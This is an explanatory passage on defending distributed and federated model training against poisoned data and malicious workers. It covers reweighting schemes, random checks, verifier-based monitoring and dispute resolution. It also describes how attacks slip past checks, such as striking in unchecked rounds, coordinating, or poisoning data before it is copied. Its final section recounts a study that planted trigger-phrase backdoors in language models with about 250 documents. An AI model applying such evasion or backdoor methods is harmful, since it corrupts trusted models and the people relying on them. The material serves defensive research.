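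The audit works only after somebody has discovered the trigger and the parties have written a search that recognises the poisoned examples. Liao and colleagues object that a cheat could claim to have lost its data. The system treats anyone who fails to complete the audit as malicious, so this excuse wouldn't help a cheat, but an honest party with a broken disk would also be blamed. Checking the commitments is also slow. Liao and colleagues put the time at 4.5 days for 27,000 records, or 2.23 hours if the system checks them in batches.

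### Many workers with little data each

Yu and Fang consider a federated system with many workers that each have only a few examples. A worker with 30 pictures of ten kinds of clothing might have three coats. If all three are labeled "shirt", the worker has no other coats to compare them with. Measuring accuracy with one worker left out doesn't help much either, since removing one of 250 equal workers changes only 0.4% of the data, and the effect could easily be smaller than the variation between random seeds. But the 250 workers together have 7,500 pictures, and the 750 or so that show coats are plenty for learning how people normally label a coat.

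The method has two phases. In the first, the server and workers train an auxiliary model, called a discriminator, to find a pattern that is common in some workers' data and rare in others'. The server lowers the weight of workers whose data stands out. In the second phase, it trains the main model by federated averaging with those weights.

The measure behind the discriminator is H-divergence, which describes how well a given class of classifiers, H, can tell two datasets apart. Each classifier h outputs either 1 or 0 for every example. The H-divergence between datasets D and D′ is the largest difference that any classifier in H can find between the shares of examples with output 1:

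$$d_{\mathcal H}(D,D')=\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\,\bigl|P_D[h=1]-P_{D'}[h=1]\bigr|$$

As defined here, H-divergence is 0 if no classifier in H can detect a difference between the two datasets and 1 if at least one can separate them perfectly. Some definitions double this value. Two workers can have entirely different photographs and still have a low H-divergence, as long as their data contain similar proportions of everything the classifiers in H can recognise.

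With 250 workers, the server needs a measure of how much the whole group differs. It also needs to take account of labels, or it would miss label flipping. An online summary of Yu and Fang's paper, on the site Paper Notes, gives the value for worker i as

$$F_i=\sum_y a_y\,P_i[\text{label}=y \text{ and } g(x)=1]$$

where g(x) is the discriminator's output for picture x, and $a_y$ sets how much label y counts. If $a_y$ is 1 for "shirt" and 0 for everything else, and the discriminator recognises coats, $F_i$ is the share of worker i's pictures that show a coat but have the label "shirt". Training adjusts both the discriminator and the $a_y$ to make the variance of these values as large as possible:

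$$\mathrm{Var}=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\Bigl(F_i-\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_jF_j\Bigr)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of worker i, and the weights add up to 1. The table shows the calculation for five equally weighted workers with 20 pictures each. The average of $F_i$ is 0.14.

| Worker | Coats labelled "shirt" | $F_i$ | Difference from average | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.0081 |
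| B | 0 | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.0196 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0016 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.0081 |
| E | 10 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.1296 |

The variance is 0.0334, and worker E accounts for 78% of it. Without E, it drops to 0.00125. A discriminator that recognised sandals would not have revealed anything unusual about E. By training the discriminator to maximise the variance, the server can find the right feature to count without knowing what the attacker did.

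### Marking workers down

The summary describes how the server turns the variance into weights.

1. The server gives every worker the same weight and a score of zero.
2. It sends out the discriminator. Each worker returns a gradient and the discriminator's output on its own data, and the server improves the discriminator until the variance is as large as it can make it.
3. The server raises each worker's score according to how far that worker deviates, relative to the worker that deviates most.
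4. It removes any worker whose score has passed a threshold and shares that worker's weight among the rest.
5. It goes back to step 2 with the remaining workers, and continues until fewer than (1 − 2α)m are left, where α is the share of workers with poisoned data.

Several passes are useful because each discriminator finds one pattern. Once the server has removed the workers that relabelled coats, the next discriminator might find a group that relabelled sandals. If no poisoned data is left, the discriminator finds chance differences between the remaining workers, and the server starts removing honest ones.

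The stopping rule removes honest workers along with poisoned ones. With 250 workers and α = 0.2, 50 workers are poisoned but the rule removes at least 101, so at least 51 of the 200 honest workers are removed too. α has to be limited because, under this rule, if a third of the workers were poisoned, the server would keep removing workers until fewer than a third remained, and those could all be poisoned. The summary gives α ≤ 1/3 as the condition for the main theorem. It also mentions a cap on each worker's weight, which prevents a handful of workers from dominating the result.

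The server never receives the workers' images, so it has to rely on what the workers report. This is reasonable if the attacker can only poison data, but a worker the attacker controls could return an ordinary-looking $F_i$ whatever its data contained.

In Yu and Fang's plots of the same workers, the poisoned one is easier to distinguish by H-divergence than by gradient. Looking for outliers among the gradients would be simpler, but a gradient combines the effects of everything in a worker's data, and in a large model it has millions of entries that all vary by chance. According to the summary, poisoned gradients were also harder to pick out in a 32-layer network than in a two-layer one.

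### How much error remains

Yu and Fang measure damage by attack loss, the error rate of the trained model minus that of the best possible model. They prove an upper bound for their own method and a lower bound that applies to any method. The table omits constant factors from all bounds and logarithmic factors from the upper bounds.

| Bound on attack loss | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
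| Upper bound with m workers | $\sqrt{1/n}+\sqrt{d/(mn)}$ | $\sqrt{1/\gamma}+\sqrt{1/n}+\sqrt{d/(mn)}$ |
| Upper bound as m grows without limit | $\sqrt{1/n}$ | $\sqrt{1/\gamma}+\sqrt{1/n}$ |
| Lower bound as m grows without limit | $\sqrt{1/n}$ | $\sqrt{1/\gamma}+\sqrt{1/n}$ |

Each worker has n examples, and d is the model's VC-dimension, which measures how flexible the model is. It is the largest number of points that the model can divide into two classes in every possible way. For a straight line in a plane, d is 3, and for a linear classifier that takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input, d is 785.

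For that classifier, with 250 workers holding 30 examples each, $\sqrt{d/(mn)}$ is 0.32 and $\sqrt{1/n}$ is 0.18. With 25,000 workers, the first term falls to 0.03 and the second stays at 0.18, so adding workers can reduce only the first part of the error. These values aren't predicted error rates, because the constants are missing.

The paper's claim that the method is "insensitive to model dimension" also needs qualifying, because a bigger network generally has a higher VC-dimension and so needs more workers before the claim holds. Even so, the method compares well with robust aggregation. The summary gives the geometric median a bound that contains $\sqrt{\mathrm{trace}(\Sigma_g)/n}$, where the trace is the total variance of all the entries in a gradient. If a million entries each have a variance of 1, the trace is a million, and adding workers doesn't reduce it. Iterative filtering, which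 repeatedly removes the gradients that add most to the variance, has a bound that depends instead on the variance in the direction where it is largest. In this example, that variance is just 1 if the entries vary independently, but the part of the bound that shrinks with more workers still depends on the number of entries.

The remaining quantity, γ, describes how similar the workers' data are. Experimenters usually simulate this by drawing each worker's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, with γ controlling the spread. When γ is high, every worker has nearly the same mix, and when it is low, most workers have examples of only a few classes. The term $\sqrt{1/\gamma}$ is 0.1 when γ is 100 and 1 when γ is 1. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the upper bound is of little use when γ is 1. Giving each worker more data doesn't help, because poisoned workers are still hard to tell apart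 from honest workers with unusual mixes.

The upper and lower bounds match only in how they depend on n and γ. If fewer workers are poisoned, the full lower bound shrinks but the upper bound does not change.

### Why more workers do not remove the error

The summary gives the full lower bound for IID data as

$$\frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)\sqrt n}$$

An extreme case shows where this comes from. Each worker has only one example, a picture of the same ambiguous garment, and 20% of the workers are poisoned. Either 62.5% of honest people call the garment a coat or 62.5% call it a shirt, and the server has to determine which.

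| What most honest people call it | Honest workers, as a share of all workers | Poisoned workers | Labels across all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 50% coat, 30% shirt | 20% shirt | 50% coat, 50% shirt |
| Shirt | 30% coat, 50% shirt | 20% coat | 50% coat, 50% shirt |

The attacker can produce an even split in both cases. A server with a hundred million workers would measure that split more precisely than a server with a hundred, but it still could not tell the cases apart and would have to guess. A right guess disagrees with 37.5% of honest labels and a wrong one with 62.5%. The average is 50%, which is 12.5 percentage points worse than the best possible model. The formula also gives 12.5 points for α = 0.2 and n = 1.

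When each worker has 30 such examples, the server can also see how many of the 30 each worker calls coats. An honest worker's count gives some evidence of which case is true, so the attacker has to use a smaller disagreement, which is 52.3% against 47.7% according to the formula. Honest workers would average 15.7 coats out of 30 in one case and 14.3 in the other, but chance typically moves a worker's count by 2.7. The counts overlap so much that the attacker can choose the poisoned workers' labels to make the overall pattern the same in both cases. Guessing now lowers accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

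| Examples per worker | 10% of workers poisoned | 20% poisoned | A third poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| 120 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Quadrupling the number of examples per worker halves the bound. The bound applies to any defence that relies entirely on the workers' data, but a server that has some trustworthy examples of its own could use them to tell which case it is in.

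### The effective poison rate

Attack loss can be tiny even when an attack succeeds, and with a backdoor it can be zero. For example, suppose an attacker wants hooded coats to be classified as shirts, and hooded coats make up 0.5% of the test pictures. If the model misclassifies all of them this way, its overall error rises by at most half a percentage point.

Yu and Fang therefore use a second measure, the effective poison rate, for how much poison still affects the model after the defence is applied. They look for a dataset that would lead to the same model if it replaced every worker's real data. The effective poison rate is the H-divergence between this "effective dataset" and clean data.

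Suppose a fifth of the workers have only poisoned examples, and some classifier in H can separate the poison from clean data. If the server weights all workers equally, the effective dataset is 20% poison and the effective poison rate is 0.2. If the server cuts those workers' combined weight to 2%, the rate falls to 0.02. A rate below α means the defence has reduced the attacker's influence to less than its share of the workers.

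According to the summary, the upper bound on this rate for IID data has the same form as the one on attack loss. With unlimited workers and a constant of 1, the bound would be below α, the fraction of workers poisoned, only if n, the number of examples per worker, were greater than 1/α². Each worker would need more than 25 examples if 20% of workers were poisoned, but more than 400 if 5% were. It is therefore harder to guarantee that the method will weaken a small attack than a large one, even though the small one has less influence to begin with.

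A low rate also doesn't prove that a backdoor has failed. The rate measures how much poison is left, and some backdoors need very little. It also doesn't include triggers that no classifier in H can recognise.

### What the experiments compared

Yu and Fang tested label flipping and backdoors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Krum, the geometric median and iterative filtering as baselines. In one set of tests, according to the summary, 200 workers had clean data and 50 had poisoned data, and each worker had between 30 and 120 examples. They measured ordinary test accuracy and "attack accuracy", which for label flipping is how often the model gives the false label the attacker wanted.

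The researchers' conference slides plot results only for label flipping on MNIST. In those results, the new method had higher test accuracy and lower attack accuracy than all three baselines, with both IID and non-IID data. According to the summary, its lead grew as the number of examples per worker fell. The researchers also varied a "poison ratio" from 0.3 to 0.9. This is probably the proportion of altered examples on each poisoned worker, since the theory doesn't allow more than a third of the workers to be poisoned.

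The non-IID result is encouraging because the theoretical upper bound is too loose to be useful at that level of heterogeneity (a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, according to the summary). But the result is hard to judge because Yu and Fang's MNIST plots don't include plain averaging as a baseline. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that plain averaging withstands poisoned labels better than leading robust aggregation rules when workers' data differ enough, and supports this with experiments. On non-IID data, Yu and Fang's method could therefore beat Krum and the geometric median without beating a server that uses plain averaging and has no defence.

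### Screening examples before local training

Marking down a whole worker wastes its good data. In the five-worker example, worker E has ten mislabelled coats and ten other pictures that may be usable. Screening individual examples or small batches before a worker trains on them could preserve the usable data.

*Data complexity-based batch sanitization method against poison in distributed learning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) trains a detection model for this purpose. The model's inputs are measures of data complexity, which describe how hard it is to separate the classes in a dataset. A common one is the share of examples whose nearest neighbour belongs to another class. In a clean batch of 100 pictures, most coats have another coat as their nearest neighbour. If an attacker relabels ten scattered coats as shirts, the labels of those ten no longer match their nearest neighbours' labels,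 and the share rises by about ten percentage points or more.

The detector checks examples in batches, using a hierarchical process. Wang and colleagues designed it this way because earlier cleaning methods were too slow for real-time use. The detector learns from examples of poisoned data, and its operators can retrain it when new attacks appear. Wang and colleagues say it is not limited to one attack or setting, though they set out to stop attacks that ruin a model's general usefulness. A backdoor in a few pictures might not change a batch's complexity enough to be detected.

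Yu and Fang's discriminator needs no examples of poison, but most workers must be clean because it compares each worker with the others. If most workers had the same poison, it would give the honest minority lower scores. A detector trained on known poison can examine each worker's data on its own, so it could still work in that situation. This kind of detector is less suited to workers with very little data. Among 30 pictures there may be only three coats, and a coat's nearest neighbour could well be a shirt even if every label is correct. An honest worker whose pictures are all coats and shirts would also have a high complexity score, because the two garments look alike.

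## The cost of checking and how often to check

A server that orders several copies of every gradient pays for them in every round, even when nothing is wrong. Computation efficiency, the share of computed gradients that go into the model update, measures this cost. (Peer evaluation mainly adds traffic instead, and leaving out one party at a time adds whole training runs.)

Suppose that at most two workers are bad (f = 2) and that each update needs 1,000 different gradients.

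| Copies of each gradient | Gradients computed | Computation efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with no checking | 1,000 | 100% |
| f + 1 = 3, enough to detect a false result | 3,000 | 1/3, or 33% |
| 2f + 1 = 5, enough for a majority vote | 5,000 | 1/5, or 20% |

Gupta and Vaidya's deterministic protocol requests the last f copies of each gradient only after a dispute. They describe it as twice as efficient as voting in every round, though the gain is a factor of 5/3 for f = 2 and approaches two as f grows. The protocol needs fewer copies each time the server excludes a bad worker, but the server can't identify a bad worker that never sends a false gradient. If f = 2 and no worker is excluded, the server requests at least three copies of each gradient until training ends.

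### Checking in randomly chosen rounds

Gupta and Vaidya's randomised scheme avoids most of this work. One worker normally computes each gradient, as in training without protection. Once the gradients arrive, the server checks them with probability q before updating the model. To check them, it sends each data point to f more workers and then follows the deterministic protocol. The workers have already sent their gradients by the time the server decides whether to check, so a bad worker can't behave well only when a check is coming.

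A round without a check has an efficiency of 1. A round with a check has an efficiency of at least 1/(2f + 1), the figure for a dispute over every data point. The expected efficiency is therefore at least

$$(1-q)\times 1+q\times\frac{1}{2f+1}=1-q\,\frac{2f}{2f+1}$$

For f = 2 and q = 0.1, this is 92%. The server can bring it arbitrarily close to 100% by choosing a small enough q.

The formula averages the efficiencies of separate rounds, so it understates how much computation checking adds. In ten rounds of 1,000 gradients each, one of them with a worst-case check, the workers compute 9 × 1,000 + 5,000 = 14,000 gradients. The server uses 10,000 of these, so the efficiency over the whole period is 71%. If the check finds no dispute, the workers compute 12,000 gradients and the efficiency is 83%. Most checks find no dispute, since the attacker loses a worker each time there is one. Random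 checking at this rate therefore adds about 20% to the workers' computation, while checking every round adds 200%.

The saving gives bad workers more time. Suppose a bad worker tampers with its gradient in each round with probability p, independently of what it did before. The server identifies it in a given round only if the worker tampers and the server checks, which has probability qp. The chance that the worker is still unidentified after t rounds is

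$$(1-qp)^t$$

With q = 0.1 and p = 0.2, that is 0.98 multiplied by itself t times: 13% after 100 rounds and 0.2% after 300.

Until then, false gradients can enter the model. If f bad workers tamper independently, at least one of them does so in a given round with probability 1 − (1 − p)^f, and the server fails to check with probability 1 − q. The chance of a corrupted step is the product

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)^f\bigr)(1-q)$$

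With two bad workers, about 32% of steps (0.36 × 0.9) are corrupt until the server identifies one of them. The share then falls to 18%.

Each false gradient has a 10% chance of being checked, so on average nine get through before the server catches a bad worker, however often the worker tampers. Tampering less often only spreads those nine over a longer period.

Gupta and Vaidya accept these errors because their training method converges to the same solution from any starting point. A false step then does no more harm than a poor starting point, and later correct steps repair it, provided the model is convex and enough rounds remain. In a deep network, a false step can send training towards a different solution, and in any model a false gradient in the last round stays in the result. A server could guard against tampering near the end of training by checking every one of the final rounds,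 which would add little computation.

### Adjusting the checks to the loss

A fixed q is a compromise between wasted computation and corrupted steps. Gupta and Vaidya propose recalculating it in every round from the current loss ℓ, the model's average error on that round's data. The server chooses the q that minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\left(q\,\frac{2f}{2f+1}\right)^2+\lambda\Bigl(\bigl(1-(1-p)^f\bigr)(1-q)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \lambda=1-e^{-\ell}$$

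The left-hand square measures lost efficiency and the right-hand one the risk of a corrupted step. When the loss is high, λ is close to 1 and the risk dominates, so the server checks often. Writing A for 2f/(2f + 1) and B for 1 − (1 − p)^f, the minimum is at

$$q^*=\frac{\lambda B^2}{(1-\lambda)A^2+\lambda B^2}$$

With f = 2 and p = 0.2, this gives the following rates.

| Current loss | λ | Probability of a check |
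|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.90 | 65% |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2% |

A classifier with ten classes has a loss of 2.3 when it gives every class the same probability, so under this rule the server checks most rounds at the start and few at the end. The server lowers f as it identifies bad workers and stops checking when f reaches zero.

The server has to guess p because only the attacker knows it. It also needs a reliable estimate of the loss. Gupta and Vaidya suggest having the workers calculate the loss on their own data and the server discard the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest.

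The rule also depends on the scale of the loss, which differs between tasks. A small language model may finish training with a loss of about 3.8, at which point the server still checks 90% of rounds and saves little. With image classifiers, the server leaves most of the later rounds unchecked. Those rounds are more attractive to an attacker, because Zhao and colleagues found that backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared. A successful backdoor doesn't raise the ordinary loss, so it wouldn't make the server check more often.

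Gupta and Vaidya also suggest that the server check unusual gradients more often, or keep a reliability score for each worker and concentrate on those with low scores. The server can also repeat some of the computation itself. If there are 20 workers and the server repeats one randomly chosen worker's share in each round, it checks each worker once every 20 rounds on average. This adds only 5% to the computation. It works even if most workers are bad, because the server compares the worker's result with its own.

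### Attacks that need only a few rounds

Random checks eventually find a worker that keeps tampering, but they offer much less protection against an attacker that can succeed with a few false updates and then stop. If each round is checked independently with probability q, an attack that takes k rounds avoids every check with probability (1 − q)^k.

| Rounds the attack needs | Escapes at q = 0.01 | Escapes at q = 0.1 | Escapes at q = 0.5 |
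|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 0.0001% |

A single round can be enough for an attack, because one worker can move a plain average to any value. To keep the chance of missing a one-round attack to 5%, the server would have to check 95% of rounds, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

Occasional random checks work fairly well against data poisoning, and much better than against a live attacker who sends false results, because an honest worker with a poisoned copy of its shard doesn't choose when to misbehave. If 5% of its examples are false and it draws 100 in each round, its batch contains at least one false example 99.4% of the time. In effect p is close to 1, and with q = 0.1 the chance of escaping detection for 50 rounds is about 0.5%. This assumes that the server can distinguish the effect of one false example from rounding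 error.

### Duplicating a pipeline

Fast attacks are more dangerous in pipeline parallelism, which engineers use when a model is too large for one machine. Each worker holds only a few of the model's layers, called a stage. It receives the previous stage's outputs, called activations, runs them through its own layers and passes the results on. Gradients then travel back through the stages. A false signal from one worker therefore affects the input of every later stage.

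*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) showed that a malicious stage could stop a language model from converging by flipping the signs of these signals or adding noise to them. Robust aggregation doesn't help with a single pipeline, because there are no other workers' versions of the signal to compare. Lu and colleagues proposed a framework that detects any such tampering within the same training step, then skips the malicious stage instead of restarting the run. They argue that robustness, efficiency and accuracy form something like an impossible trinity, so protection always slows training.

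Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) write in *SENTINEL* that the framework needs a duplicate of every worker, so out of 320 workers, 160 train the model and 160 repeat their work. Checking workers at random would take less computation, but they reject it because some attacks on a pipeline ruin training within a few steps.

### Running averages instead of copies

An alternative, SENTINEL, checks every signal without repeating any computation. Several workers run each stage in parallel on different batches of data and send all their signals through trusted machines called verifiers, which compare each signal with a running average of earlier ones.

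1. For the first 1,000 steps, only honest workers take part, and the verifiers record what normal signals look like.
2. At each step, the verifier updates the average m for its stage from the mean $\bar h_t$ of the workers' signals:

$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\bar h_t$$

3. It measures how far each worker's signal is from the previous average in four ways: the average difference between entries, the squared distance after rescaling, the share of entries with the opposite sign, and the difference between the two distributions of values.
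4. It flags the signal if any of these measurements is too far from its recent median. The verifier keeps adjusting the limits so that only a small share of recent normal measurements, such as 1%, would fall outside them.
5. It leaves a flagged signal out of the average and warns the other verifiers, so that they don't blame honest workers further along the pipeline. On the way back, it replaces the gradients for that batch with their running average.
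6. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a measurement is about 100 times over the limit. A run of 100 clean steps cancels one violation.

The researchers set β, the weight on the previous average, to 0.9 for activations. If one entry of the average is 2.0 and the workers' current mean is 2.5, the new average is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.05. Ordinary variation between batches mostly cancels out, but the average still follows gradual changes in the model. In a test with attackers who sent old activations, a version without the running average, which compared signals only with the current mean, banned so many honest workers that only 23% of its bans were correct, and the model's loss ended at 6.25 instead of about 3.83.

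The verifiers do so little arithmetic that they can run on ordinary processors. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues price one at $0.154 an hour, against $1.212 for a worker with a GPU. At those prices, 32 verifiers for 128 workers would add about 3% to the cost. The increase may be smaller in decentralised systems that already use such machines to route signals between stages. The researchers calculate that SENTINEL trains twice as fast as full duplication.

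Most of the tests used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, spread over 128 workers and trained for 5,000 steps. In the tests below, a quarter of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious. A higher loss means a worse model.

| Attack | Attackers banned | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
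| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise shaped to resemble normal activations | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

For the zero and noise attacks, banning an attacker took between six and seven steps on average. This delay does little damage because the verifier replaces the affected gradients from the first flag. SENTINEL missed every attacker that flipped gradient signs, but those attacks did much less harm. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious, training with a fixed limit still approaches a solution, though the remaining error grows with the limit.

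SENTINEL also banned every attacker who knew the method and kept the same kind of running average, since their averages covered only part of what the verifiers saw. Coordination was more of a problem, because false alarms rose significantly when more than about 60% of the malicious workers attacked at the same time. In the main tests, only a quarter of them did.

SENTINEL performed less consistently on larger models. With four billion parameters and 176 workers, it banned 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, only 37.5% of SENTINEL's bans were correct when attackers sent old activations.

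The requirement for an honest majority at every stage is also hard to meet when stages are small. In the tests, each stage had eight workers, at most three of them malicious. If each worker were malicious with probability 0.375, independently of the others, about 35% of stages would have four or more malicious workers. The researchers give a formula for how many malicious workers the system can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random. For 16 stages of eight workers and 99% confidence, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. With 100 workers per stage, it allows about 31% to be malicious.

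SENTINEL also doesn't inspect training data. It is designed to stop attackers from disrupting training, and it assumes that honest workers run the first and last stages, where the data and labels enter. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the remaining threats. If the training text is poisoned from the start, every honest worker will produce signals that reflect the poisoning, and the running average will include those signals as normal.

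### The cost of false alarms

Any check with a tolerance or a statistical limit sometimes flags an honest worker. Suppose a server gives each of 1,000 shards to two workers, and 1% of honest pairs return results that differ by more than the tolerance. Each round then has ten false alarms on average, and almost every round has at least one.

Ordering a third copy for each of these ten shards adds only ten training jobs to the original 2,000, or 0.5%. The delay is more serious, because the server can't order a third copy until it has compared the first two. If a rerun takes as long as the original job, nearly every round takes twice as long. False alarms also mean that disputes are no longer limited to f rounds, because a dispute between two honest workers doesn't expose a worker the server should exclude.

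If the server excludes workers after a single alarm, and each honest worker has a 1% chance of a false alarm per round, the server would lose about 63% of its honest workers within 100 rounds. In federated learning, it would also lose their data, and the honest workers most likely to set off alarms are those with unusual data that nobody else can supply.

A violation counter like SENTINEL's helps only if false alarms are rare enough. If an honest worker sets off false alarms at a rate of 1% per step, the chance that another follows within 100 steps is 63%. The chance that four more follow, each within 100 steps of the last, is about 16%. Such a run would get the worker banned without any of its violations being cancelled, and the worker would set off about 40 false alarms in 4,000 steps. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance that an alarm starts such a run falls below one in 10,000. Real alarms may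 come in clusters, which would make bans more likely than calculated here.

SENTINEL banned 92.3% of the attackers in a test with mixed attacks and three malicious workers out of eight at each attacked stage, and 83.7% of its bans were correct. These percentages fit a run with bans on 36 of 39 attackers and seven honest workers. The final loss was only 0.01 higher than in training without an attack, so the remaining workers could evidently replace the seven. They could do so because all the workers at a stage draw on the same source of text.

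Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable also depends on how many workers are bad. Among 1,000 workers with ten bad ones, a test that catches all ten will also flag about ten honest workers, so the false discovery rate, the share of flagged workers who are honest, is about half. Qian, Wang and colleagues designed a detection procedure, ByMI, that controls this rate directly. Each worker splits its data into parts, which the procedure uses to calculate a score for that worker. Honest workers' scores fall symmetrically around zero, so about as many lie above 3 as below −3. If 40 workers score above 3 and four score below −3, about four of the 40 are probably honest, a false discovery rate of 10%. The server can adjust the cut-off until this estimate reaches the target rate.

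### Training some shards on the server

A server with its own computing power can use it to reduce both kinds of loss. The second scheme in *Data poison detection schemes for distributed machine learning*, called semi-distributed machine learning (semi-DML), uses the server this way and adds a method for allocating the available resources.

The server can allocate its capacity in two ways. It can train some shards at the start of the round, which gives it trusted results and leaves less work for the workers, or it can wait for the comparisons and then retrain disputed shards. The earlier example shows why the choice matters. Two workers train each of 20 shards, and the server can train six shards per round. Each worker is compromised with probability 0.3, and a compromised worker corrupts all its results.

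If the server trains six shards at the start, the workers train the other 14. On average, the workers' results conflict on 5.9 of these, and the server has to discard those results. If the server instead keeps all its capacity in reserve, the workers' results conflict on an average of 8.4 of the 20 shards. The server then retrains up to six of those, and only two or three remain unusable. The reserve saves more data because the server uses it only on shards that it would otherwise lose. But because the workers train every shard, two compromised workers have more chances to send matching false results. This happens on an average of 1.8 shards, compared with 1.3 when the server trains six at the start.

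If the probability that each worker is compromised is only 0.05, a round has 1.9 disputes on average, and a reserve of six leaves about four places idle. The server would do better to train four shards at the start and keep two places for disputes. It can estimate the dispute rate from earlier rounds and adjust this split as training continues.

*Data poison detection schemes for distributed machine learning* reports that, in simulations, the optimal allocation cut wasted resources by 20–100% compared with schemes that lacked it. The paper's abstract gives this figure but doesn't define waste. In the example above, resources are wasted when server capacity sits idle or when workers train shards whose results the server discards. A larger reserve means fewer discarded results but more idle time. A 100% cut means that no waste remained in at least one simulated case. The range reflects how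 badly the other schemes divided their resources as well as how good the new method is, and it doesn't show how much faster training became.

### Settling disputes one gradient at a time

The server can settle a dispute without retraining a whole shard. The gradient coding scheme of Hofmeister and colleagues narrows a dispute down by halving, and the server computes only a few single gradients. Extra copies reduce that number further but give the workers more to do.

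Hofmeister and colleagues calculate the resources needed by a group with ten bad workers, 10,000 gradients per round and a model with a million parameters. Each worker adds up its gradients and sends the total, which takes 2 MB at 16 bits per parameter.

| Workers per gradient | Gradients the workers compute | Most the server has to compute | Totals sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 110,000 | 10 | 22 MB |
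| 12 | 120,000 | 5 | 24 MB |
| 13 | 130,000 | 3 | 26 MB |
| 16 | 160,000 | 1 | 32 MB |
| 21 | 210,000 | 0 | 42 MB |

With 21 workers, the scheme is the same as DRACO's majority vote. Using 11 instead cuts communication by 48% and the workers' computation by almost as much, but the server has to compute up to ten gradients. Going from 11 workers to 12 saves the server five gradients but adds 10,000 for the workers, so using the fewest copies nearly always takes the least computation.

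Extra copies are more useful for protecting against slow or unresponsive workers (stragglers). With f + u copies, the server can finish the round without waiting for up to u − 1 stragglers. In the example, 13 workers per gradient allow for two stragglers, though the server may have to compute ten gradients instead of three.

The messages that settle disputes are tiny. If two workers' totals differ, the server can restrict the whole search to one parameter where they differ. At each halving, one worker sends a single number, and the other replies with one bit to accept or reject it. By Hofmeister and colleagues' formula, the 11 workers send at most about 300 bytes to settle all their disputes, on top of their 22 MB of totals.

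However, these messages must be sent one after another, because each question depends on the previous answer. The same example can take up to 290 rounds of messages, or 14.5 seconds at 50 milliseconds per round. That delay is tolerable if computing 10,000 gradients takes several minutes, but not if it takes one second. As with Verde, the search also works only if honest workers' results match exactly.

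## Poisoned data that passes the checks and honest data that fails them

Extra copies and dispute searches give the server the result an honest worker would get from the data it received, but they can't show whether that data was correct.

### Poison that precedes copying

Suppose a server gives workers A, B and C copies of a shard with four pictures of coats. The model has one parameter, and each correctly labelled picture produces a gradient of 2, so the average is 2. If someone relabels one coat as a shirt, that picture's gradient becomes −6 and the average falls to 0.

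| What happened | A reports | B reports | C reports | Result of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed a label | 2 | 2 | 2 | The server accepts 2 |
| An attacker changed C's copy | 2 | 2 | 0 | The server accepts 2 and blames C |
| An attacker changed the source before copying | 0 | 0 | 0 | The server accepts 0 |
| The same, but C's owner corrected the label | 0 | 0 | 2 | The server accepts 0 and blames C |

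When the source is poisoned, all three workers honestly compute a gradient of 0, and the vote is unanimous. Using eleven copies would give the same result. The server would also get 0 if it computed the gradient itself, because its original contains the false label. If only C's copy had the label corrected, the server would permanently exclude C under Gupta and Vaidya's protocol, even though C would be the only worker with clean data.

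The same thing can happen without an attacker. Liao and colleagues describe a skin cancer detector that classified any picture with a ruler in it as melanoma, because most of its training pictures of malignant growths had ruler markings. Anyone looking through the pictures could have spotted the pattern, but in a secure joint computation no party is allowed to see another's pictures, so such a flaw can go unnoticed.

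The best remedy is to test the model on data collected in a different way, not just data from a different owner. If doctors at every hospital put a ruler next to growths that worry them, a detector that relies on the ruler will seem to work on every hospital's pictures. Testing it on pictures from a hospital that never uses rulers would reveal the fault, because the detector would miss the melanomas.

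Checksums can reveal changes made to the data after a trusted publisher listed the checksums, but not poisoning that happened earlier. The server could also train on two independently collected datasets and compare the models. Even without poisoning, the models would differ because their training examples differ, so the server would need a much looser tolerance than it does for identical copies of the data.

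### Backdoors that the evaluators never trigger

Accuracy tests on clean, independent data still miss a backdoor if none of the evaluators' examples contains its trigger. A backdoor also needs surprisingly little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 indicated noticeable degradation.

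With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100, the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no extra protection.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much of a worker's shard these documents would take up if a server divided the training text equally among its workers.

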